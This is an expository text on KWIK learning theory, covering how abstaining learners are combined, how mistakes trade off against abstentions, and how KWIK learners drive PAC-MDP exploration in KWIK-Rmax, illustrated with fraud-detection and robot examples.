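Designers can build KWIK learners for complicated problems out of learners for simple ones. Suppose the inputs fall into separate groups, each with its own KWIK learner. The input-partition algorithm passes each input to the learner for its group and returns that learner's answer, including ⊥. The total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the individual learners' bounds.

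The designer also has to adjust δ. If each of k learners could fail with probability δ, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as kδ. Each learner therefore runs with δ/k, and the overall bound is the sum of Bᵢ(ε, δ/k), where Bᵢ is the bound of learner i. If the bank has five new merchants and wants ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 overall, each merchant's coin learner runs with δ = 0.01 and needs 265 samples instead of 185, for a total of 1,325.

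Memorization is the special case of input partition in which every input forms its own group. Li and colleagues also use input partition to learn the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. With n states and m actions, there are n²m combinations of state, action and next state, and the algorithm learns the probability of each as if it were the bias of a separate coin. The bound on abstentions is of the order of (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ). With ten states and four actions, the algorithm has 400 probabilities to learn.

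The cross-product algorithm handles inputs with several parts, such as a robot's position and its battery level. One learner predicts the position, another predicts the battery level, and the algorithm abstains whenever either of them does. The bound on abstentions is the same sum as for input partition, because each abstention comes from at least one learner. The actual number can be lower, since a single observation may teach several learners.

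### Combining learners that may disagree

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what kind of function the target is. There may be k hypothesis classes for the same inputs, each with its own KWIK learner, and only one of the classes may contain the target. Li and colleagues' union algorithm runs all k learners side by side and applies the following rules:

1. If any learner abstains, the algorithm abstains too, and it passes the correct output to the learners that abstained.
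2. If all the learners predict but their predictions differ, the algorithm abstains in order to find out which of them are wrong.
3. If all the learners give the same prediction, so does the algorithm.

Whenever the algorithm sees a correct output, it permanently removes every learner that predicted something else. Learners that abstained stay in.

For example, suppose the target maps a number x either to its distance from an unknown point c or to the height of an unknown straight line at x. The distance learner abstains at most twice, since it is the one-dimensional version of the planar-distance algorithm. The line learner also abstains at most twice, because a line has two unknowns, its slope and its height at zero. The environment presents the inputs 2, 8 and 1.

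| Input | Distance learner | Line learner | Union algorithm | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | ⊥ | 3 |

After two answers, each learner has one hypothesis left. The only point at distance 2 from 2 and distance 4 from 8 is c = 4, so the distance learner predicts 3 for the input 1. The only line through both observations has slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3, so the line learner predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the algorithm abstains, observes 3 and removes the line learner. It then uses the distance learner and never abstains again.

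In general, the union algorithm's bound is the sum of the learners' bounds plus k − 1. The sum covers the learners' own abstentions. Each additional abstention comes from a disagreement and removes at least one learner, so there can be at most k − 1 of these before only one learner is left. In the example the bound is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but the algorithm abstained only three times, because the sum counts each of the first two abstentions once per learner, although a single answer served both learners.

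The union algorithm also shows why the KWIK definition limits abstentions even when the hypothesis class does not contain the target. The line learner received data from a function that wasn't a line. Without this limit, it could have kept abstaining forever, which would have forced the whole algorithm to do the same.

### Disagreements in the presence of noise

The union algorithm removes a learner after one wrong prediction, which would be a mistake with noisy observations. Suppose one learner estimates a 0.8 probability that a payment is fraudulent and another estimates 0.3. If the payment is legitimate, the first learner's estimate may still be correct. Li and colleagues' noisy union algorithm therefore scores the learners over many disagreements.

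With two learners, the algorithm runs each with accuracy ε/4 and failure probability δ/3. If either learner abstains, the algorithm abstains and passes the observation to each learner that abstained. If both predict and their predictions are no more than ε apart, the algorithm predicts the average. At least one learner is within ε/4 of the true probability, and the average is within ε/2 of that learner's prediction. The average is therefore within 3ε/4 of the true probability, which meets the required accuracy of ε.

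If the two predictions are more than ε apart, the algorithm abstains and observes a 1 for fraud or a 0 for a legitimate payment. It then adds the squared difference between prediction and observation to each learner's total. Suppose the true chance of fraud is 0.8. The total for the learner that predicts 0.8 grows by an average of 0.16 per payment, because it grows by 0.04 in 80% of cases and by 0.64 in the rest. The total for the learner that predicts 0.3 grows by an average of 0.41. The difference, 0.25, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. The worse learner may have the lower total for a while by chance, but after enough payments its total is very likely to be higher, and the algorithm then removes it.

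The smaller the gap, the longer this takes. Li and colleagues show that (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) disagreements are enough in the worst case, when the predictions are only just over ε apart. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,276. If the gap is always 0.5, as it was between 0.8 and 0.3, the same inequality requires only about 131. The stricter accuracy also requires more samples. A coin learner needs 185 samples on its own but 3,830 inside the noisy union, where it runs at ε/4 and δ/3.

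With k learners, the algorithm compares them in pairs. Comparing every pair separately would make the number of disagreements grow with k², but Li and colleagues reduce this to the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). The full bound also includes the learners' own abstentions, with ε/4 and δ/(k + 1) in place of ε and δ.

If every class contains just one model, the learners have nothing to learn and never abstain. The algorithm then abstains only when they disagree, which makes it a noisy form of enumeration. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove a bound of the same order for a Bayesian learner that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Its models' predictions may depend on all the earlier symbols.

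The Bayesian learner gives its K models equal prior weights and predicts with their weighted average. It permanently removes a model from its set of plausible models if the probability that model gave to the data so far ever falls below δ times the probability that the average gave them. The learner predicts only when every plausible model is close enough to the average, and otherwise it abstains.

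Suppose the bank gives equal prior weights to its three hypotheses, that 10%, 50% or 90% of payments are fraudulent, and sets δ = 0.05. Suppose also that every payment is fraudulent. After two payments, the probability of the data is 0.01 under the 10% hypothesis and about 0.357 on average across the three hypotheses. The ratio is 0.028, which is below δ, so the learner excludes the 10% hypothesis. It excludes the 50% hypothesis after the seventh payment.

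This learner is unlikely to exclude the true model, because the chance that the ratio for the true model ever falls below δ is at most δ. To limit the abstentions, Lattimore and colleagues take the largest disagreement between the average and any plausible model in each round and add these up over all rounds. With high probability, the sum is at most of the order of K ln(K/δ). Each abstention adds more than ε² to the sum, because the proof measures disagreement by a squared distance, so the number of abstentions is at most of the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ).

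Unlike a standard KWIK learner, this one sees the next symbol in every round, even after a prediction. It also excludes models gradually, as evidence against them builds up. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their method is more efficient in practice than an earlier algorithm for the same task, which keeps every model until it has a fixed number of samples that distinguish the models. Hutter later helped design the imitator, whose rule for asking includes enumeration as a special case.

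### Four levels of learners

Li and colleagues' most elaborate example combines four of these algorithms to learn a factored Markov decision process, in which several variables describe each state. For a delivery robot, these might be its position, its battery level and whether it is carrying a parcel. The designer doesn't know which variables affect which, such as whether carrying a parcel drains the battery faster.

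At the bottom, coin learners estimate probabilities, such as the chance that the battery level drops when the robot moves with a parcel. Above them, input partition assigns one coin learner to each combination of an action and the relevant variables. A cross product then combines the predictions for position, battery and parcel into a prediction of the whole next state. At the top, a noisy union runs one such learner for every possible pattern of dependence and removes the patterns that predict badly. Because each level has a KWIK bound, the combined algorithm has one too.

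The bound depends on how many patterns the noisy union has to compare, and that number can be very large. In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no general measure of a hypothesis class that would determine how many abstentions it requires, so they had to find a separate argument for each class.

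## What it costs never to be wrong

Suppose exactly one of a bank's cards is stolen, and the bank's program has to decide which payments come from it. If card numbers are n-bit strings, there are 2^n cards and 2^n hypotheses, one for each card. Learning theorists call this class the singletons, because each hypothesis classifies a single input as fraud.

A program that may make mistakes can label every payment legitimate until it misses a fraud. That fraud identifies the stolen card, so the program makes at most one mistake. Sayedi and colleagues show that a KWIK learner does much worse on the same class, because any card it hasn't seen might be the stolen one and it has to abstain and ask about each new card. If there are 2^n cards and the stolen one comes last, the learner asks 2^n − 1 questions to avoid one mistake, which is 1,048,575 questions when n = 20.

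Both programs learn very little from an honest payment, which clears one card out of a million. The guessing program was right about that payment, so it learns this without making a mistake. The KWIK learner has to ask, even though a guess would have been correct, because a one-in-a-million risk of error is still too high when the penalty for an error is infinite.

### More classes that are hard without mistakes

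The same thing happens with conjunctions, which are rules that hold only if every condition is met. Suppose each payment has n yes-or-no features, and fraudulent payments fit a pattern such as "from abroad, at night and not to a regular merchant". A pattern may require some features, forbid others and ignore the rest.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes begins with an impossible pattern that both requires and forbids each of the n features, which makes 2n conditions. Nothing fits this pattern, so the learner at first labels everything legitimate. Whenever it misses a fraud, it drops the conditions that the fraud did not meet. The first mistake removes n conditions, and each later mistake removes at least one more. The learner never drops a condition that belongs to the true pattern, because every fraud meets all of those. It therefore makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 21 with 20 features.

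A conjunction that specifies all n features fits only one combination of them, and every combination has such a conjunction. A KWIK learner may therefore have to abstain on 2^n − 1 combinations before it sees a single fraud. Li and colleagues gave a lower figure, on the order of 2^(n/2), in 2008 and revised it to the order of 2^n in 2011.

The same problem can arise when frauds are common. Suppose a payment is fraudulent if it exceeds some limit, and there are a million possible limits. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses at least halves their number with each mistake, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. Against a KWIK learner, the environment can keep choosing an amount on which exactly one remaining hypothesis disagrees with the rest. If the majority is right each time, each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, and the learner abstains 999,999 times. Sayedi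 and colleagues show that enumeration's bound of |H| − 1 is tight for every class in which the environment can always find such an input. The bar with ten patrons is not such a class, because the first abstention there eliminates at least nine hypotheses.

### Allowing a few mistakes

In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues worked out how much less often a learner has to abstain if it is allowed k mistakes, and found that allowing even one makes a large difference.

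Suppose there are a million hypotheses and k = 1. For each input, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each label. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner predicts what the larger group predicts. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If a prediction is wrong, the true hypothesis was in the smaller group, and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. The learner is not allowed another mistake, so it switches to enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is at most 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed.

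With k = 2, the learner can take its first risk earlier. It abstains only if the smaller group has more than 10,000 members, which can happen at most 100 times. A mistake leaves fewer than 10,000 hypotheses, and the learner then lowers its threshold to 100. After at most 100 more abstentions or a second mistake, about 100 hypotheses remain, and enumeration adds at most 100 abstentions, for a total of at most 300. In general, allowing k mistakes reduces the number of abstentions to at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

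Sayedi and colleagues connect this algorithm to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because the search ends when the egg breaks. Enumeration is equally slow for the same reason. With two eggs, the person can skip floors and, if the first egg breaks, use the second to check the skipped floors one by one.

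The best plan makes each jump one floor shorter than the last. The first drop is from floor 14, the next from floor 27, then floor 39, so each additional drop is offset by having one fewer floor to check later. The jumps 14 + 13 + … + 1 add up to 105, so 14 drops are enough for 100 floors. For n floors, the plan takes about √(2n) drops.

In the learning problem, the floors correspond to hypotheses and the first broken egg to the one permitted mistake. A learner that keeps lowering its threshold in the same way needs about √(2|H|) abstentions. For a million hypotheses, that is about 1,414 instead of 2,000.

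These results rely on the learner seeing the correct label in every round, because it can only learn from mistakes it finds out about. The KWIK protocol would never reveal them. A real bank finds out about some of its mistakes. Its customers complain about frauds it missed, but a customer whose honest payment is declined may use another card instead.

The algorithm also has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are 2^100 of them. Sayedi and colleagues therefore look for faster methods for particular classes, such as monotone disjunctions, in which a payment is fraudulent if it has at least one of several unknown warning signs. Learning this class in the KWIK model can also require exponentially many abstentions.

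Their method sorts n features into known warning signs, harmless features and undecided ones. A payment with a known warning sign is fraudulent, and a payment with only harmless features is legitimate. Otherwise, the program predicts fraud if the payment has two or more undecided features and abstains if it has just one. A wrong prediction of fraud shows that at least two undecided features are harmless, and an abstention settles one feature. So if the program makes M mistakes, M is at most n/2 and the program abstains at most n − 2M times.

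With 20 features, a program that always answers may make 20 mistakes. If each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of 0.1, its total penalty can reach 20, while the abstaining program's total never exceeds 10.

Sayedi and colleagues also adapt the counting algorithm to linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of input with a flat boundary. Infinitely many boundaries are possible, so the learner compares volumes of possible boundaries instead of counting them, and estimates those volumes by random sampling. This works if every input lies at least a fixed distance from the true boundary.

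### A dimension for learners that abstain

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the number of hypotheses, although classes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. For learners that must always answer, Littlestone had already found a measure that accounts for the class's structure. This measure, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes the environment can force on the best deterministic learner.

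The environment's plan is a tree of inputs, starting from one input and branching on each label the environment reveals. The environment always reveals the opposite of the label the learner predicts. To keep the game fair, every branch must end at a hypothesis that agrees with all the labels revealed along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

Zhang and Chaudhuri extend the idea to learners with a budget of k mistakes. The environment now also needs a reply to each abstention. The extended Littlestone dimension, written here as D(V, k), is the largest number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention that the environment can force when V is the set of remaining hypotheses. It is 0 when only one hypothesis is left. Otherwise, for a finite class, it follows from two equations:

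D(V, 0) = 1 + max D(V[x, y], 0)

D(V, k) = 1 + max min{D(V[x, y], k − 1), D(V[x, −y], k)} for k ≥ 1

Here V[x, y] contains the hypotheses in V that give input x the label y, and −y is the other label. The maximum is over labels y and inputs x on which the hypotheses disagree. With no mistakes left, the learner has to abstain on such an input, so the environment picks the label that prolongs the game most. With mistakes left, the learner can predict or abstain, so the second equation contains a minimum. If it predicts −y, the environment reveals y and the mistake budget falls by one. If it abstains, the environment reveals −y and the budget stays the same. Wrongly predicting y would leave the same hypotheses as abstaining, but with a smaller budget.

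Suppose the bank's limit is 100, 200, 300 or 400 dollars, and payments up to the limit are legitimate. With k = 0, the environment can present payments of 200, 300 and 400 dollars in turn and label each one legitimate. This forces the learner to abstain three times, and each label eliminates one hypothesis.

With k = 1, asking first about 200 dollars works less well for the environment. Three of the four hypotheses say "legitimate", so the learner gives that answer, and if it is wrong, the learner knows that the limit is 100. The environment does better to ask about 300 dollars, which splits the hypotheses into two pairs. The learner either abstains or makes a mistake, and one more such round settles which of the remaining two hypotheses is right. D is therefore 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1.

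Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm predicts whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, and abstains when they disagree and it has no mistakes left in its budget. Otherwise, it works out the longest game that could follow each of its three possible answers and chooses the answer whose longest game is shortest. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner with the same budget can guarantee a smaller total of mistakes and abstentions.

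For yes-or-no questions without noise, D(H, 0) equals the best KWIK bound a deterministic learner can have, which makes it the "dimension" Li and colleagues were looking for in 2008. It also applies to infinite classes. But it doesn't cover outputs that are probabilities or quantities, so coin learning and noisy linear regression still need their own proofs. Computing it can also be laborious, because solving the equations amounts to solving the whole game.

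For finite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri give an easily computed upper bound. A tree that forces t rounds on a learner allowed k mistakes has at least as many branches as there are ways to choose up to k + 1 things out of t. Each branch needs its own hypothesis, so the number of ways cannot exceed |H|, which limits t. The table shows both bounds for a million hypotheses. Its second column uses the better threshold rule for one mistake and the majority rule for 19.

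| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, bound from 2010 | Mistakes plus abstentions, bound from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

Most of the benefit comes from allowing the first two or three mistakes. The newer bound is exact for the class of a million possible payment limits, so no algorithm can improve on the last column for that class.

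For other classes, the trade-off is abrupt. Suppose there are infinitely many cards and at most three are stolen. A learner that is allowed three mistakes never needs to abstain, because it can label every payment legitimate except those from cards it already knows are stolen. If it is allowed only two, Zhang and Chaudhuri's result implies that the environment can force any number of abstentions. Once two mistakes have revealed two stolen cards, the learner has to abstain on every new card, in case it is the third stolen one.

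### Combining mistakes and abstentions in one loss

A designer who can say how bad an abstention is relative to a mistake does not need a separate budget for each. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) defines the learner's loss as the number of mistakes plus c times the number of abstentions, where c is how bad an abstention is relative to a mistake. With c = 0.1, ten mistakes are as bad as a hundred abstentions, and the bank cannot tell from the loss alone which of the two it got.

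The analysis limits regret, the difference between the learner's loss and that of the best rule in the class, chosen with hindsight, rather than the loss itself. A limit on regret makes sense even if no rule in the class is perfect. But if the best rule has a loss of 500, a learner with a regret of 20 has a loss of 520, and most of that could come from mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* treats KWIK as a special case with an infinite penalty for a mistake, provided the learner sees the label in every round.

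Like KWIK, *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) counts mistakes and abstentions separately, and its learner sees the label only when it abstains. The paper objects that KWIK treats abstention as temporary. For example, a KWIK learner stops abstaining on a merchant's payments once it knows that half of them are fraudulent, although it would be more useful to keep sending them to an analyst. The paper therefore compares its learner with a rule that makes few mistakes but may abstain regularly, and it drops the fixed limit on abstentions.

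### When an adversary chooses only some of the inputs

A KWIK learner has to say "I don't know" so often partly because the framework assumes that an adversary chooses every input. If the bank's limit can be any real number, Zhang and Chaudhuri's dimension is infinite for every k, because the adversary can always pick another payment in the range still in doubt. If payments were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, that range would soon be so narrow that payments would rarely fall in it.

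For random inputs, the relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Payment limits have a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the limit, a single amount can be legitimate or fraudulent, but no limit makes the larger of two amounts legitimate and the smaller one fraudulent.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke and colleagues combine the two situations. The bank's honest customers supply random inputs from a fixed distribution, and thieves insert as many others as they like. The learner never finds out which inputs the thieves inserted, although the labels it sees are always correct. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was random. If the learner knows the distribution, its expected total error over T rounds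 is on the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) improved this to on the order of d log T mistakes, with at most two expected abstentions on random inputs. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives at most 48 mistakes.

Their learner scores the remaining hypotheses. For each k from 0 to d, it multiplies β^k by the probability that these hypotheses could label k fresh random inputs in every possible way, then adds up the results. The parameter β sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. When an input arrives, the learner computes the score that would follow from each possible label. It abstains if both scores would be above three quarters of the current one, and otherwise predicts the label with the higher score. A mistake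 therefore cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and cannot fall below 1 while the true hypothesis remains, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.

For payment limits, the score is 1 + βw, where w is the probability that a random payment falls in the range still in doubt. It follows that the learner can abstain only if w is less than 1/β. With β equal to a million, it keeps guessing until the range contains less than a millionth of honest payments, which takes at most 20 mistakes. After that, the learner may abstain on every payment that thieves send from inside the range, but an honest customer will almost never be affected.

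This guarantee limits the inconvenience to honest customers but, unlike a KWIK bound, does not limit the total number of abstentions, so thieves could still overwhelm the analysts. The limit on mistakes also grows slowly with the length of the run.

Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Without that knowledge, the learner must judge what is normal from a history that thieves may have filled with misleading payments. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. This guarantee applies to oblivious adversaries, which fix their insertions in advance. Its balanced version limits mistakes and abstentions on random inputs to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the combined total to the order of √(dT) and proved that no learner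 can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For d = 1 and a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √(dT) is 1,000. Their rate also holds when the learner sees no label after abstaining, the reverse of the KWIK protocol.

Adaptive adversaries, which react to what the learner has done, remain harder. The result for a known distribution covers them, but for an unknown one, Blanchard and colleagues need an extra condition on the class, which linear classifiers satisfy. Even then, with p input variables, their bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵(log T)⁵. For two variables and a million rounds, that expression is about 16 million, far more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is useful only on much longer runs.

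## From abstaining predictor to acting agent

Li and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they designed KWIK for agents whose actions determine what they observe. By 2008, several reinforcement learning algorithms already had a polynomial limit on the number of steps in which they would perform poorly. Each tracked which parts of its environment it had learned well enough to rely on. Littman argues in *KWIK Learning* that KWIK algorithms underlie all these results.

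### Optimism about unknown states

One of the earlier algorithms is Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. An Rmax agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. After a set number of tries, it treats that state-action pair as known and relies on the average reward and next-state frequencies it has observed. Until then, it assumes that the pair gives the highest possible reward forever, so it has a strong reason to try that action. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) describes such algorithms as a formal version of an older principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent with three paths followed the same principle when it assumed that an unknown edge had zero cost.

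Counting tries is a simple form of KWIK learning, in which the learner abstains on each pair a fixed number of times and then predicts. KWIK-Rmax, the general algorithm of Li and colleagues, works with any KWIK learner. The designer supplies one learner for the transitions, meaning the probabilities of each next state, and another for the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

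1. It asks both learners about every state-action pair.
2. If both learners predict, it copies their predictions into a model of the environment.
3. If either learner abstains, it writes into the model that the action leaves the state unchanged and pays a reward of 1 every time.
4. It computes the best policy for this model.
5. It takes the action that this policy recommends in the current state, then observes the reward and the next state.
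6. If a learner abstained on the pair it has just tried, it passes the observation to that learner.

Only the pairs that the agent tries count towards the KWIK bound. A learner may abstain on thousands of pairs in line 1, but those questions are hypothetical, and the learner receives no observations from them.

Line 3 makes unknown pairs look better than almost anything else. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no policy can be worth more. If an unknown pair is three steps away and those steps give no reward, going there is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The agent goes there unless it knows of a policy worth more.

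### The PAC-MDP guarantee

To say what such an agent achieves, Strehl and colleagues use a definition that Kakade proposed in 2003. It compares two values at every step. One is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from its current state s if it goes on following its algorithm, written Vᴬ(s). The other is the most that any policy could expect from the same state, written V*(s). A step counts as bad if

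Vᴬ(s) < V*(s) − ε

An algorithm's sample complexity of exploration is the number of bad steps it takes over the whole run. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition does not limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are.

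The central theorem for KWIK-Rmax is that a KWIK-learnable class of Markov decision processes always yields a PAC-MDP algorithm. If the transition learner abstains at most B_T times and the reward learner at most B_R times, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of

(B_T + B_R) / (ε(1 − γ)²)

The proof depends on the model being optimistic. The model is accurate about known pairs and overestimates unknown ones, so the best policy's value in the model is at least about its true value. The agent follows the policy with the highest value in the model, so its own policy's value there is at least as high. If that policy is actually more than ε worse than the best one, the model must be overestimating it, which can only happen through unknown pairs. An unknown pair can add at most 1/(1 − γ) to a policy's value, so the agent must have a chance of at least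 about ε(1 − γ) of reaching one within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, since later rewards carry little weight. On average, the agent therefore takes at most about 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) bad steps for each observation of an unknown pair. After B_T + B_R such observations, the learners have no abstentions left.

The learners also have to be more accurate than the agent as a whole, because small errors add up over many steps of planning. The required accuracy is on the order of ε(1 − γ) for the reward learner and ε(1 − γ)² for the transition learner. For n states and m actions, we can substitute the transition learner's accuracy into the KWIK bound for learning each transition probability separately, then substitute the result into the theorem. This gives n²m/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), the bound Strehl and colleagues report for Rmax.

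Even for a small problem with ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), the expression comes to 400 million steps. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for practical problems. A class with more structure has a smaller KWIK bound, and by the theorem this gives a smaller bound for the agent.

### Why the learner has to abstain

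A PAC learner or a mistake-bound learner can't replace the KWIK learner here. Suppose an agent has ten buttons and a row of ten bits, all initially 0. Each button either flips its own bit or does nothing, and the agent doesn't know which buttons work. At each step, it can press one button or wait. Its reward is the share of bits that are 1, minus 0.01 if it presses a button.

A learner can satisfy a mistake bound of ten by assuming that every button is dead until it sees that button work. In the agent's model, pressing a button then reduces reward by 0.01 and achieves nothing, so the agent waits. The learner correctly predicts that nothing will change while the agent waits, so it never makes a mistake, and the agent never earns any reward.

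PAC learning fails in a similar way. If the agent only waits, all its data come from waiting, and the rule "no button works" has zero error on such cases. The PAC guarantee does not cover the cases that would arise if the agent started pressing buttons.

A KWIK learner must abstain on a button it has never seen pressed, because both hypotheses about that button are still possible. KWIK-Rmax therefore tries each button, and after at most ten abstentions it knows which ones work. A mistake-bound learner that assumed every button worked would also make the agent explore, but the mistake-bound definition doesn't require optimistic guesses.

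### Experiments without a teacher

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, tested agents that had to learn which variables affect which. Their algorithm, Met-Rmax, runs a noisy union over the possible patterns of dependence.

In one test, the agent managed eight computers connected in a ring. A computer whose two neighbours were running had a 5% chance of failing at each step, and each failed neighbour added 30 percentage points. The agent could reboot one computer or do nothing. Its reward was 1 for every running computer, minus 1 if it rebooted one. It was told that each computer's state depended on at most three computers, but not which three, which left 56 possible sets. The bound for SLF-Rmax, the best earlier algorithm, grows with the square of that number (3,136), while the bound for Met-Rmax grows with the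 number itself. Met-Rmax also learned much faster than SLF-Rmax in the experiment, although an agent given the correct dependencies in advance was faster still.

The other simulated test, which Diuk and colleagues ran ten times, was a stock-trading problem with three sectors of two stocks each. Met-Rmax did as well as the agent that knew the pattern in advance, within the margin of error.

These results support the method more than the guarantee. In the stock-trading test, Diuk and colleagues searched for the smallest number of samples that still led to an optimal policy, and each learner started predicting after only seven. By the coin learner's formula, seven samples guarantee almost nothing, only that an estimated probability is within about 0.51 of the true one with 95% confidence.

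Diuk and colleagues also used a small LEGO robot on a flat surface with an overhead camera. They divided the surface into two artificial terrains. The same commands had opposite effects on each, so "left" on one meant "right" on the other. The robot had four ways of dividing the surface into terrains, and only one matched the real effects. It earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for leaving the surface and lost 0.025 for every other step.

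An agent that knew the correct division soon earned a reward of 0.75 per episode. The KWIK-based agent, which had to find the correct division itself, reached the same policy but earned somewhat less over ten episodes. A third agent used all four divisions at once, which split the surface into many small terrains that it had to learn separately. Its total reward fell below −28 before it found the optimal policy. A fourth agent, which relied on one of the wrong divisions, never learned to reach the goal.

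*Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models* (Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues, 2009) applies a related idea to continuous positions. Its agent sorts places into types, such as kinds of terrain, and learns how each action moves it on each type. The paper reports good performance in using real car data to plan a drive to work and in steering a small robot over varying terrain.

### Exploring a fatal action

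When the bank's program abstains, an analyst decides about the payment, but when a learner inside KWIK-Rmax abstains, the agent has to find the answer itself by taking the action and observing what happens. Not knowing the result of an action therefore becomes a reason to take it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent responds to uncertainty in the opposite way, by planning for the worst.

The LEGO robot lost one point when it left the surface, and it began the next episode back at the start. Suppose a robot works on a high platform and gets no second attempt. Its designers have told it that its usual job gives a reward of 0.8 per step, which is worth 8 in total with γ = 0.9. The one action it has never tried would take it over the edge. On the ground below, every action gives a reward of 0 and none leads back up.

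The learner abstains on the untried action, so KWIK-Rmax values it at 10. Because 10 is more than 8, the robot steps off. The learner is right to abstain, since it has no data about the action. The damage comes from KWIK-Rmax's rule of assigning a high value to any action on which the learner abstains.

The PAC-MDP count for this run is as follows, with any ε below 8:

| Step | Where the robot is | Expected reward under its algorithm | Best possible from there | Counts as bad? |
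|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Ground | 0 | 0 | No |
| Every later step | Ground | 0 | 0 | No |

The robot has lost everything it could have earned, but only one step counts as bad. Once it is on the ground, no policy could earn more than 0, so its behaviour is optimal by definition. A robot that spent its first hundred steps on harmless experiments and then did its job forever would have about a hundred bad steps.

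Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why theorists judge agents this way. Like Kosoy, they consider an agent whose first action may be an irreversible mistake it could not have foreseen. Judging the agent from its current state avoids penalizing it for an arbitrary wrong choice. But the count would be the same even if someone who knew about the edge had been standing next to the robot.

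Strehl and Littman also propose average loss, a measure based on the rewards an agent actually collects. At each step, they subtract the discounted reward the agent went on to receive from the best it could have expected from its state, then average the differences. Using this measure makes little difference in the case of the robot on the platform. Its loss is 8 at the first step and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.008 over a thousand steps.

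### Learning from demonstrations

One way to avoid such accidents is to have a person show the agent what to do. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Abbeel and Ng warned that an agent that steers towards poorly understood states could easily crash an autonomous helicopter. Their agent starts with data from a human at the controls. The hunch.net blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* summarises the rest of the method as a loop in which the agent builds a model from the data, computes the best policy for that model and tries it out. If the policy doesn't work well, the agent adds the new experience to its data and starts again. Abbeel and Ng prove that the agent comes close to the human's performance without exploring on purpose, provided that the environment is a finite Markov decision process or has linear dynamics.

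Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues extended this to many more environments in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (2010). In their protocol, the agent first attempts the task on its own. If the teacher then believes it has a better policy, it demonstrates that policy from the same starting state. The agent sees the actions, the resulting states and the rewards. Seeing the rewards allows it to learn to do better than its teacher.

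An agent that receives demonstrations needs only a mistake-bound learner. If a 20-bit lock opens for only one setting, an agent on its own may have to try all 1,048,576 settings, but a single demonstration reveals the right one. If some of the bits don't matter, the agent can use the mistake-bound method for conjunctions, and 20 demonstrations are enough. Pessimism about untried settings would otherwise keep the agent from exploring, but the teacher's demonstrations supply the experience it lacks.

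Walsh and colleagues tried the method on a LEGO robot acting as a taxi. A human gave demonstrations by driving it by remote control, and training continued until the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starting points. The robot needed 5 demonstrations and 159 steps of learning when it already knew how the walls would affect it, and 10 demonstrations and 516 steps when it had to learn that too.

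### Combining exploration with a teacher

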